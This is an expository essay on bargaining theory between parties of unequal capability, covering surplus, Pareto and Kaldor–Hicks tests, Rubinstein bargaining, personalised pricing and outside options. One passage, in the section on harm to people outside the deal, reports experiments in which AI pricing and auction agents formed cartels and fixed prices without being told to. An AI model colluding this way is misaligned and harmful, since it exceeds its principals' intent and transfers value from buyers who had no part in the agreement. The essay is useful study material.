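# Mutual gains and one-sided gains in negotiation between parties of unequal capability

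## The bargaining problem and what it means to be the stronger party

In bargaining, people or organisations that could gain from cooperating try to agree on the terms. Employers and unions bargain over wages, families bargain when they sell a house, and governments bargain over tariffs. The economist Abhinay Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how to do it.

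The parties to a negotiation are often unequal. Someone who has been out of work for a long time may accept almost any wage, and an employer who knows this can keep most of the gain from the hiring. A party with an advantage in time, knowledge or skill can use it to look for terms that increase the total gain, which may also help the other side, or to take a larger share of the existing gain, and a single deal usually involves some of both.

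### A machine for sale

Suppose a machine costs a seller 60 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer. If they trade at a price of 80, each gains 20. At a price of 95, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5. At any price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, which add up to 40. Economists call this total the surplus, which is how much more the parties get in total with a deal than without one.

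Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. The seller's is 60 and the buyer's is 100. The prices from 60 to 100 form the bargaining range, the set of terms that leave both parties at least as well off as they would be with no deal. Muthoo gives a similar example in which Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, so they are in effect dividing a surplus of £20,000.

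A party's no-deal payoff is what it gets if the talks fail. For the machine, both no-deal payoffs are zero, since the seller avoids the cost and the buyer keeps the money. If a second customer has offered the seller 70, however, the seller's no-deal payoff rises to 10. Its reservation price then rises to 70, the bargaining range shrinks to prices from 70 to 100, and the surplus from dealing with the first buyer falls to 30. The surplus falls even though the machine is as useful to that buyer as before, because the surplus is measured against the alternatives to a deal.

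None of these figures determines the price. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained that any price within the range is better for both sides than failure, so at any price at least one party would have been willing to concede more. If both know the limits of the range, the other party knows this too. Each is then guided by what it expects the other to accept, which depends on what the other expects of it. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote, and he looked to the parties' tactics to explain the outcome.

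The mathematician John Nash (1950) had already put the situation in general form in *The Bargaining Problem*. As Roth (1977) restates it in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, a bargaining problem consists of a set *S* of pairs of payoffs, one pair for each agreement the two parties could reach, and a disagreement point *s*, the pair they receive if they reach none. Nash assumed that *S* is bounded and convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set lies inside it. Convexity is a mild assumption because the parties can always agree to toss a coin between two outcomes. A fair coin toss between the prices 70 and 90 gives each side an expected gain of 20, and one between a price of 80 and no deal gives each an expected gain of 10. With such lotteries included, the possible outcomes of the machine sale fill a triangle whose corners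 are no deal, the whole 40 for the seller, and the whole 40 for the buyer. Nash then derived a rule that selects one point of the set as the solution.

### Conflict and common interest in the same negotiation

A situation is zero-sum when whatever one party gains the other loses. It is positive-sum when the parties' gains can add up to more than zero. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treated pure conflict and pure common interest as two extremes and called everything between them a mixed-motive or bargaining game. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they choose the same station and Holmes wins it when they choose different ones, the game is zero-sum. If both win whenever they meet, their interests coincide completely.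 The game is mixed-motive if both win by meeting but the station that is better for one is worse for the other.

Schelling also gave a graphical test, in which each outcome is a point and each axis shows one party's payoff. In pure conflict, all the points lie on a line that slopes downward, and in pure common interest they lie on a line that slopes upward. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points joined by an upward-sloping line and at least one pair joined by a downward-sloping line. The machine sale is mixed-motive by this test. Moving from no deal to a price of 80 raises both the seller's and the buyer's payoffs from 0 to 20. Moving from 80 to 90 raises the seller's payoff to 30 and lowers the buyer's to 10.

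Most negotiations combine a positive-sum question, whether to trade at all, with a zero-sum one, the price. Changing the price within the range both parties would accept gives one party exactly what the other loses. Schelling's earlier essay drew the same line between an "efficiency" side of bargaining and a "distributional" side. On the efficiency side, an insurance firm that offers cash instead of repairing a client's car may save money and also please the client. If so, the settlement is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. If two lorries loaded with dynamite come face to face on a single-lane road, which driver has to reverse is a distributional question, although both want to avoid a collision.

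A contest over shares can shrink the total. A seller who insists on 99 may get it, or may lose the sale and with it the whole 40. Muthoo describes strikes, trade wars and costly delays as cases in which parties with a common interest in agreement reached it late or not at all. Such losses are one reason a party's gain is a poor guide to how much value its negotiating has added.

### Measuring what each side gains

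Money is a convenient measure when parties bargain over a machine, but a couple negotiating over housework, or two governments negotiating over a border, need a different one. Game theorists use utility, a number that represents how an agent ranks outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that many theorists define utility by the agent's pattern of choices and make no claim about feelings, so it can apply to a firm or a country as well as to a person. In its simplest, ordinal form, utility records only the order of preferences. If someone prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, the numbers 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 represent those preferences as well as 3, 2 and 1 do.

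Bargaining theory needs cardinal utility, which captures the size of the differences between outcomes as well as their ranking. Theorists infer these sizes from choices between gambles. If a person is indifferent between *b* for certain and an even chance of *a* or *c*, then *b* lies halfway between *a* and *c* on that person's scale. But the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature.

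In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. On the numbers Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. These gains cannot be compared to determine who did better, because each man's numbers describe only his own preferences and the two scales have no common unit. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would raise his gain to 50, but he would have the same goods and make the same choices.

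Adding up different people's gains requires the extra assumption that the gains can be measured in the same units. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes comparing how well off two people are from comparing how much each would gain from a change. The sum requires the second kind of comparison. Many economists and philosophers reject both kinds, arguing that we each have direct access only to our own mind. Harsanyi thought they greatly exaggerated the difficulty. People make such comparisons whenever they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and in his view they are estimating how someone with a given temperament, upbringing and history would respond to given circumstances. The estimates can be wrong, especially across cultures, but that doesn't make them meaningless. He conceded that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as how much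 pleasure other people take in an esoteric form of art.

Ng points out in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists can analyse Pareto optimality without comparing people's utilities, but need such comparisons for questions of equality and distribution. Even someone who rejects these comparisons can therefore say whether the machine sale benefits both parties. It is harder to say whether a price of 80 divides the benefit equally. That price divides the monetary gain equally, and Nash accepted money as an approximate measure where each party's utility rises roughly in proportion to the sums at stake. But if the buyer is a large company and the seller is a workshop about to miss its payroll, a gain of 20 may matter far more to the workshop.

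### Principals and representatives

Many negotiators, such as estate agents and union officials, act for someone else. The person or organisation they act for is the principal, and the human or AI that negotiates is the representative. The gains and losses in the bargaining problem are the principal's, although the representative may have interests of its own.

Using a representative can change a negotiation. In one of Schelling's cases, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house, and the board cannot meet again for months to raise the limit. If the seller knows this, the agent's inability to offer more gives the buyer an advantage. In another case, the representative has its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist settling an accident claim, because the company has to protect its reputation in future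 claims.

A party can also become a stronger negotiator by hiring a representative. A small firm with an excellent lawyer may be the more capable party and still be the one that has to reach a deal.

### What makes a party stronger

The stronger party in a negotiation is the one with more of whatever capability is at issue. The most familiar source of advantage is information, such as when the seller of a house knows that it has serious defects and the buyer does not. Another is foresight, the ability to calculate several moves ahead, including how the other side will respond to each offer. A third is persuasion, which changes what the other side believes. Schelling distinguished deceiving someone about the facts from convincing them of one's resolve. He added that the truth is usually easier to prove than a falsehood, since a doctor or an auditor can vouch for it.

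Patience is the ability to wait without losing much. A union with a large strike fund can hold out longer than one without, and so can a firm with a warehouse full of finished goods. Commitment, by contrast, means giving up a choice. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who learns of the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

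Scale, the ability to run many negotiations at once, can make a commitment more believable. A union that deals with many plants can say that a concession at one would weaken its position at all the others, but a company with a single plant can't make that argument. Force differs from the other advantages because it may not need the other side's agreement. Powell (1996) studied bargaining in which a party may stop negotiating and try to impose a settlement, as ethnic groups may do when they disagree about their rights under a new constitution.

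A good no-deal payoff is separate from all of these. A brilliant negotiator may have fewer possible buyers for the machine than a dull one. By Muthoo's reasoning, a rival offer helps the seller only if it is better than the price the two parties would otherwise agree on. Suppose they are equally patient and would settle at 80. A rival offer of 70 raises the seller's reservation price but does not change the settlement, because the buyer knows that the seller would rather take 80 than leave for 70. An offer of 90 makes the threat to leave credible, so the buyer has to match it.

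Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a larger share of the surplus. It often comes from capability, but Schelling warned against equating the two. Intelligence, wealth and military strength are "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining, he wrote, and are sometimes disadvantages. A threat of mutual destruction has no effect on an opponent too dull to understand it. A government that cannot collect its own taxes may receive aid that a better-run government would not. If "stronger" meant "the one who gets more", the claim that stronger parties get more would be true by definition. Researchers therefore have to identify capability by what a party can do, and then investigate how it affects the terms.

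Nash originally assumed that the two parties were equal in bargaining skill, and he considered only cases in which neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Three years later, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) dropped the consent restriction and extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

Dropping both assumptions raises three questions. How does one party's greater capability change the total gain from a negotiation and each party's share of it? Does the weaker party's power to refuse a deal protect it, given that a stronger party may be able to shape what happens after a refusal? What would be a fair result between parties of unequal skill, when Nash's solution looked fair partly because the parties were equally skilled?

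## Gains for both sides and transfers between them

So far the parties to the machine sale have had only the price to settle. Suppose the buyer's production line is idle and the seller could deliver early. Early delivery would raise the seller's cost by 10, to 70, and the machine's value to the buyer by 30, to 130, so the surplus would rise from 40 to 60. The price determines how the buyer and seller divide the extra 20.

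| Agreement | Seller's gain over no deal | Buyer's gain over no deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delivery at 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Early delivery at 80 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Early delivery at 100 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Early delivery at 125 | 55 | 5 | 60 |

### Pareto improvements, transfers and compensation

Moving from standard delivery at 80 to early delivery at 100 is a Pareto improvement, since each party's gain rises from 20 to 30. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier when no Pareto improvement on it is available. All three early-delivery agreements in the table are on the frontier, including the one that leaves the buyer with 5, because the gains in each add up to 60 and neither side can get more unless the other gets less. Standard delivery at 80 is off the frontier, even though it splits its surplus equally.

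A transfer is a change in terms that gives one party exactly what the other loses. Raising the price of early delivery from 100 to 125 transfers 25 from the buyer to the seller and leaves their combined gain at 60. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents that bargain over purchases, also treats a price change as a transfer and adds that other terms can create surplus when the two sides weigh them differently. Early delivery does this because it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

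One change in terms can both create surplus and transfer it. Going from standard delivery at 80 to early delivery at 125 adds 20 to the total surplus, because early delivery is worth 30 more to the buyer and costs the seller 10 more. The higher price also transfers 45 from the buyer to the seller. The seller therefore ends up 35 better off and the buyer 15 worse off.

That change is not a Pareto improvement, but it passes a weaker test named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Here the seller could hand back 20, leaving it with a gain of 35 and the buyer with 25, when each had 20 before. If the seller keeps the money, the buyer has less than before. Anyone who calls the uncompensated change an improvement is judging that the seller's increase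 of 35 outweighs the buyer's loss of 15. That judgment compares one person's welfare with another's, which the test seems to avoid because it depends only on what payments are possible.

### The choice of baseline

Early delivery at 125 is a Pareto improvement on no deal, because the seller gains 55 and the buyer gains 5. Compared with standard delivery at 80, the same agreement leaves the buyer 15 worse off. A claim that a deal benefits both sides is therefore incomplete without a baseline. If the parties were about to sign at 80 when the seller brought up early delivery, that deal is the natural baseline. If the seller would never have agreed to 80, the buyer's alternative may have been no deal. A stronger party may also be able to shift the baseline with a threat.

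A positive-sum deal increases the parties' combined payoff, but the term doesn't specify how they divide the gain. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks AI negotiators, therefore scores the total and the shares separately. It calculates each side's surplus over its no-deal payoff, compares the total surplus with the largest the scenario allows, and records each side's share. Early delivery at 125 is fully efficient and gives the seller 92% of the surplus, while standard delivery at 80 is 67% efficient and splits the surplus equally. These measures don't show whether a very unequal split wrongs the party with the smaller share, which is a moral question.

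### Creating and claiming value

Negotiation researchers took their terms for these activities from labour relations. In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, first published in 1965, McKersie and Walton (1991) used "distributive bargaining" for competitive behaviour meant to influence how limited resources are divided, and "integrative bargaining" for problem-solving that increases the joint gain. They worked from transcripts of real labour negotiations and from interviews. Walsh recounts in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years* that the United Automobile Workers would not let McKersie sit in on its internal meetings during talks with International Harvester, but a union official agreed to brief him after each one.

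Whether an issue such as price or delivery offers a joint gain depends on what the parties want and which terms they are free to change. *Moving Negotiation Theory from the Tower of Babel* reports an argument by James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar at Harvard, that even the division of money is not inherently distributive or integrative. For instance, if the buyer is short of cash this quarter and the seller can borrow cheaply, a later payment at a slightly higher price may suit both.

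David Lax and Sebenius described a "negotiator's dilemma" between creating value and claiming it. Sebenius (2012), in *Negotiation Analysis*, treats this tension as inherent in negotiation and as something for negotiators to manage. It arises because a party must reveal information to find a better deal, and the other side can often use that information against it.

Suppose the price of the machine is still open, and each side must decide whether to be frank about early delivery. If both are frank, they agree on early delivery at 100 and gain 30 each. If both are guarded, they settle on standard delivery at 80 and gain 20 each. If only the buyer is frank and admits that its production line is idle, the seller holds out for 125, gaining 55 and leaving the buyer 5. If only the seller is frank and admits how little early delivery costs it, the buyer holds out for 75, gaining 55 and leaving the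 seller 5. Each side therefore does better by being guarded whatever the other does, gaining 55 rather than 30 if the other is frank and 20 rather than 5 if the other is guarded. Both end up with 20 when they could have had 30, a pattern game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Real negotiators, however, can reveal a little at a time and stop if the other side does not reciprocate.

### The mistaken belief that the total is fixed

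Negotiators also miss joint gains because they don't look for them. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies which found that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. A buyer who thinks this way assumes that if early delivery is worth 30 to it, early delivery must cost the seller about 30. Thompson and Hastie called this the fixed-sum error and distinguished it from the incompatibility error, in which the parties want the same thing and fail to realise it. A seller with a full warehouse may be as keen on early delivery as the buyer is, and the two may still compromise on a later date that suits neither. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so correcting one may not correct the other.

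Thompson and Hastie, in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found the fixed-sum assumption in negotiators' numerical estimates, their ratings and what they said when thinking aloud. Many became less biased as they talked, and most of the learning took place in the first few minutes. Negotiators who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. Those who missed or underestimated the potential for joint gain were less successful.

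Negotiators often miss outcomes that both sides prefer. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a simulation by Thompson with eight issues, on two of which both parties wanted exactly the same outcome. On at least one of those two issues, 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome. Pairs that did agree on it often believed, wrongly, that they had beaten the other side. Thompson and Hrebec's later meta-analysis of 32 studies, cited in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), found that parties missed an outcome they both preferred in about one in five agreements.

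Yang and Nyarko tested a remedy for both secrecy and oversight, the "post-settlement settlement" that Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. The parties first reach a deal in the ordinary way. A neutral third party then interviews each of them in confidence and proposes a revision, which takes effect only if both accept it. Their first deal is therefore the baseline. In the machine sale, once standard delivery at 80 is settled, a buyer that admits its line is idle can no longer end up with 5, because it can refuse any change and keep its 20. The parties can still contest the price of early delivery, since any price from 90 to 110 is at least as good for both as their first deal, and a frank buyer might end up paying close to 110.

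In the experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat, and a language model, GPT-4.1, acted as the neutral party for some of them. Both sides accepted its proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added other terms, such as payment dates and help with transferring the domain. Only 12 of the 75 pairs had included such terms in their own agreements. Average satisfaction with the final deal was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 among pairs without the model's help.

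The acceptances suggest that people saw the new terms as Pareto improvements, but the researchers did not score the terms' value. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention people received in the interview, which the comparison group did not have. The instructions also told participants that they were not competing with each other for their bonuses, which may have made them more willing to agree. Still, the acceptance rate was far higher than with earlier software. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko review, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it. Yang and Nyarko attribute such results partly to systems that relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating and made them reopen the talks themselves.

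### When one side takes the whole surplus

An efficient outcome doesn't guarantee the weaker party any minimum share of the gains. Suppose a seller can supply three machines, at a cost of 60 each, to buyers who value them at 100, 90 and 70. If it has to charge everyone the same price, its best price is 90, which sells two machines for a profit of 60. The first buyer gains 10, the second gains nothing, and the third doesn't buy. Now suppose the seller knows exactly what each buyer would pay and charges each just under that amount, which economists call perfect price discrimination. It sells all three machines and makes a profit of almost 80. Every mutually beneficial sale takes place, but the buyers' combined surplus falls from 10 to almost nothing.

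Real sellers can only estimate what each customer would pay. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, studied what such estimates are worth at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose customers are businesses. In September 2015 the company quoted 7,866 new customers a monthly price chosen at random from ten, ranging from $19 to $399. The researchers combined the responses with details customers gave when registering, such as their location and the benefits they offered employees, to estimate how sensitive each customer was to price. They then calculated the most profitable single price, $327, and the most profitable price for each customer, which ranged from $126 to $6,292.

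Compared with the single price, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% and cut customers' total surplus by 25%. Yet 63% of customers would have faced a price below $327, and the losses fell on the minority who were willing to pay the most. Customers as a group lost more than the firm gained, so the change was not even a Kaldor–Hicks improvement. By contrast, perfect discrimination among the three machine buyers increased the combined surplus of both sides. A planner who gave extra weight to customers with little surplus could still prefer the personalised prices. Dubé and Misra found that customers' welfare rose on two measures that apply such weights. Withholding data from the firm didn't reliably protect customers. In several simulations, their surplus fell further when the firm could use less information about them.

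About a quarter of the personalised prices exceeded $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the results for those customers are extrapolations. When the researchers capped prices at $499, the most that ZipRecruiter's managers would consider, customers' surplus fell by only 2% and profit still rose by 8%. A second experiment tested the capped prices on about 5,300 new customers. The capped prices brought in $41.59 per prospective customer, against $37.79 for a single price of $249. The difference was close to what the model had predicted but fell just short of statistical significance.

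Whether personalised pricing helps or hurts customers depends on the baseline. ZipRecruiter had been charging everyone $99, so every personalised price was an increase. A customer quoted the median personalised price of $277 would pay $178 more than before, but $50 less than the most profitable single price, $327. Dubé and Misra used $327 as their baseline because they expected a maturing company to learn its best price eventually. The company actually adopted $249, and the capped personalised prices cut customers' surplus by 11% compared with that price. Customers who chose to buy were still better off, by their own estimate, than with no deal, whatever price they paid.

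Customers often cannot make these comparisons, because they see only their own price. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, describes a test in which volunteers ordered the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had four different prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Instacart said its price tests were randomised and used no personal data.

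A buyer might protect itself by instructing an AI agent to insist on a share of the surplus, but this can prevent trades that would have helped both sides. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a fixed share of the product's value and a buyer's agent demands the same share. Suppose the share is 20%, and the seller's agent estimates the value at 120 while the buyer's agent estimates it at 100. The seller's agent asks for 96, the buyer's agent will pay at most 80, and there is no sale. If the product costs 60 to supply, any price between 60 and 100 would have benefited both sides by their own estimates.

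### Harm to people outside the deal

A deal can be a Pareto improvement for the people who make it and still harm others. Suppose two sellers can each supply a machine at a cost of 60, and two buyers each value one at 100. If the sellers compete on price, they undercut each other until the price is close to 60, and each buyer gains almost 40. If the sellers instead agree to charge 95 and take one buyer each, each seller gains 35 and each buyer gains only 5. The sellers' whole gain is a transfer from the buyers, who had no part in the agreement. A third buyer who values a machine at 80 would not buy at 95, so the possible gain of 20 from that sale would be lost to everyone.

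Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School uses the term "parasitic value creation" for deals in which the parties seek benefits for themselves and overlook the harm to outsiders. The Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking* gives the example of the drug company Merck, which sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, and kept making them under contract. Ovation then raised their prices at least tenfold. The sale appears to have benefited both companies and spared Merck the bad publicity of raising the prices itself. In an experiment modelled on the case, participants were more forgiving of a large price rise that followed a sale than of a smaller one that the original owner made directly. Participants who saw both versions, however, recognised the indirect rise as ethically problematic.

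Bazerman advises negotiators to ask whether a deal produces a net increase in value to society. This is close to the Kaldor–Hicks test, and a deal can pass either test while leaving outsiders worse off and uncompensated.

AI representatives can form cartels without being told to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three to eight AI agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave them a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In a simulated auction described in the forum report *Emergent price fixing by LLM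 auction agents*, every model tested used the messaging channel to form a cartel and enforce price floors, although no prompt had suggested it.

Anthropic's agents matched one another's prices to the penny even when they couldn't communicate directly, by watching a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it is weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Competing sellers with equal costs would also tend to charge the same price, close to cost, so identical prices suggest collusion only if they stay well above cost.

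The difference matters for regulation. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, which provided landlords with software for setting rents, and treated the company as a party to the landlords' coordination. Manchon reports that a settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' current non-public data in its models. Such a rule would not stop agents from matching prices through public listings.

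## How capability changes the total gain and each side's share

In the machine sale, early delivery raised the surplus from 40 to 60. A more capable seller may think of early delivery and may also get a higher price for it. Game theorists have mostly modelled such effects one capability at a time, assuming that each party cares only about its own payoff. In some of their models, the less capable party gets the better terms.

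### Patience

Suppose the seller makes one offer, the buyer accepts or refuses it, and the talks end. Economists call this the ultimatum game. Osborne (2018) shows in *ECO2030* that its only subgame perfect equilibrium gives the proposer the whole gain. In such an equilibrium, each party's plan is its best option at every point in the game, which rules out threats it would not carry out. The buyer might threaten to refuse an offer that leaves it a tiny gain, but once the offer is made, refusing would only lose it money.

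*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes two parties who take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Delay makes a deal worth less to each side, and each knows how much less it is worth to the other. A party's discount factor, δ, measures its patience. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now.

Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the seller asks for on its turn, and *y* the share that the buyer offers the seller on the buyer's turn. The buyer offers just enough to make the seller accept now instead of waiting a round for *x*, so *y* = δ₁*x*, where δ₁ is the seller's discount factor. By the same reasoning, the seller leaves the buyer exactly what waiting would be worth to it, so 1 − *x* = δ₂(1 − *y*). Substituting the first equation into the second gives the share of whoever makes the first offer, here the seller:

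*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If the seller's discount factor is 0.9, the buyer's is 0.8, and the seller makes the first offer, the seller gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71% of the surplus, which is 43 of the 60. If the buyer goes first instead, the seller still gets about 64% because it is more patient. If both have a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller goes first, the seller gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and the 3 points above half come from going first. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears but the advantage of patience remains. In the limit, a buyer that loses value from delay three times as fast as the seller gets a quarter of the surplus.

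A small difference in patience can greatly change how the gain is split. Rubinstein also studied parties that pay a fixed cost for each round of delay. If a round costs the seller 1 and the buyer 2, and the seller makes the first offer, the seller gets the whole 60. Refusing would cost the buyer 2, and its best counteroffer would leave it only 1, because the seller would reject anything below 59 and wait another round to get 60. If the costs are swapped, the seller gets only 1, even though it still goes first.

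In these equilibria the parties agree at once, so nobody actually pays for delay. Patience changes the shares and leaves the total at 60.

### Skill as a weight

A seller may also do better because it argues well or judges people well, and Rubinstein's model has no place for that. Economists often represent all such advantages by a single number, the seller's weight α, which lies between 0 and 1. The asymmetric Nash solution is the agreement that maximises

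(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^α × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1−α)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the seller's and buyer's payoffs from the agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their no-deal payoffs. A weight of one half gives Nash's own solution, in which neither party has an advantage in skill.

When the parties are dividing money and care about it in proportion to the amount, each gets its weight times the surplus. If a seller with weight α gets *g* out of a surplus *M*, the product is largest where α/*g* = (1 − α)/(*M* − *g*), so *g* = α*M*. From a surplus of 60, a seller with a weight of 0.75 gets 45 and the buyer gets 15, at a price of 115.

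Inferring a weight of 0.75 from a 45–15 split only restates the split, so the weight needs an explanation from outside the formula. Patience can explain it. If offers follow each other quickly and the buyer loses value three times as fast as the seller, the seller ends up with 75% of the gain.

The risk that talks break down pushes the shares towards equality. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, being tough wins a party a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The party with the larger share loses more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough. If the seller gets 45 and the buyer gets 15, an extra 10% risk of failure reduces the seller's expected gain by 4.5 and the buyer's by 1.5. Rasmusen's basic model ends in an equal split, but giving one side more "bargaining strength" can make the split unequal.

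### When the weaker party gains from a more capable counterpart

A buyer is better off facing a skilled seller than an unskilled one if its smaller share of the larger surplus exceeds its old share of the old surplus. Let the unskilled seller have weight α and produce a surplus *M*, and let the skilled seller have weight α′ and produce *M*′. The buyer gains if

(1 − α′)*M*′ > (1 − α)*M*

Suppose the unskilled seller would have agreed to standard delivery at 80, which gives the buyer 20 of the surplus of 40. The skilled seller finds early delivery and raises the surplus to 60. The buyer then gains only if (1 − α′) × 60 is more than 20, so the seller's weight α′ must be below two thirds. At a weight of 0.6, the buyer gets 24. At 0.75, it gets 15, which is better than no deal but 5 less than with the unskilled seller. The seller gains if its weight is above one third, so both sides gain when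 the weight is between one third and two thirds.

If the seller is better only at holding out on price, *M*′ equals *M* and the buyer always loses. But if the seller's skill raises the surplus to 400, the buyer gains even when the seller keeps 94% of it. The stronger party's share is therefore a poor guide to whether the weaker party is better off for having met it.

The shares can also affect whether the surplus grows. Suppose arranging early delivery costs the seller 12 in staff time before the price is settled. A seller that keeps half of any surplus would gain only 10 from the extra 20 and wouldn't arrange it, while one that keeps three quarters would gain 15 and would go ahead. The second seller increases the total, but its buyer gets 15, less than the 20 that the first seller's buyer gets from standard delivery.

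### Alternatives to the deal

Suppose the parties are equally skilled and patient, and another customer has made the seller an offer that would give it a gain of 20. One way to predict the terms is to treat 20 as the seller's no-deal payoff and split the remaining 40 equally. The seller then gets 40 and the buyer 20.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, considered this method naive. They analysed bargaining in which a party can leave to take up its alternative, known as its outside option. Their analysis leads to the outside-option principle, which Muthoo applied to rival offers. Under this principle, an alternative affects the terms only if a party would otherwise prefer to take it. Without the other customer, the two would settle on 30 each, so an offer worth 20 to the seller does not change the terms. If the offer is worth 35, the seller gets 35 and the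 buyer keeps 25, whereas splitting the remainder would have given the seller 47.5. In their experiment, the principle predicted the results well compared with the conventional method.

The right method depends on how the seller would come to receive the 20. The outside-option principle applies when leaving is the seller's own choice. Splitting the remainder makes sense when a chance event could end the talks, such as the buyer's lender withdrawing. Each round of delay then risks leaving the seller with 20 and the buyer with nothing, so the buyer is more anxious to settle. Splitting the remainder also makes sense if the seller earns income during the dispute, such as by renting out the machine.

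Each side's share also depends on when a party can leave. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared a "bazaar", where only the party that receives an offer can leave, with a "high-tech market", where the party that made the offer can also leave after the other refuses it. Theory predicts that the first proposer gets much more in the high-tech market, because refusing an offer there may end the negotiation instead of only delaying it. Sloof's experiment broadly supported this prediction.

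In some models, a party's alternative sets only the minimum it will accept. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* presents one in which a worker with a better offer elsewhere can quit after either side rejects a proposal. If both sides are patient enough, the wage can be anything from the outside offer up to the level that gives the worker the whole net surplus. The worker may also quit in equilibrium, which does not happen in earlier models.

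### Private information

The models above assume that each party knows what a deal is worth to the other. Suppose instead that the seller's cost is 70 and that the buyer's value is equally likely to be 130 or 90, but only the buyer knows which. If the seller names a final price of 90, it always sells and gains 20. If it names 130, it sells half the time and gains 60 per sale, for an average of 30. It therefore charges 130, and half the time it loses a sale that would have produced a surplus of 20.

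A rule that fixed the price at 80 would save every trade in this example. In 1983, however, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under broad conditions no bargaining rules can prevent all such losses. A buyer and a seller negotiate over one indivisible item. Only the seller knows its cost, and only the buyer knows its value. The cost and value are drawn independently from continuous distributions whose ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Each party tries to maximise its expected monetary gain. Under these assumptions, no bargaining rules can secure every trade in which the value exceeds the cost unless an outsider provides a subsidy or one of the parties takes part at an expected loss.

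A buyer gains by understating what the good is worth to them, and a seller by overstating their cost. A procedure that gets them to trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost has to reward both for being truthful, and these rewards add up to more than the surplus that is meant to fund them.

If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the value is at least 25 above the cost. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the potential surplus. Delay can add to the loss. A buyer can show that its value is low by holding out, because a buyer with more to gain loses more by waiting, but the wait reduces the gain left for both parties to share.

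Better inference about the other side can recover this lost value or merely shift value from one side to the other. If the seller in the example could tell which kind of buyer it faced, it would charge one kind just under 130 and the other just under 90, and never lose a sale. Its average gain would rise from 30 to nearly 40, and neither kind of buyer would be worse off, since neither gained anything before.

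Now suppose only a quarter of buyers have the high value. A seller that can't tell them apart earns an average of 15 per buyer by charging 130 and 20 by charging 90, so it charges 90. Every worthwhile sale takes place, and the high-value buyers gain 40 each. A seller that can tell them apart charges those buyers nearly 130 and takes almost all of the 40, without adding any sales. The same skill created value in the first case, where the seller's ignorance was preventing sales, but here it only transfers value from buyers to the seller.

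### Commitment and the strength of weakness

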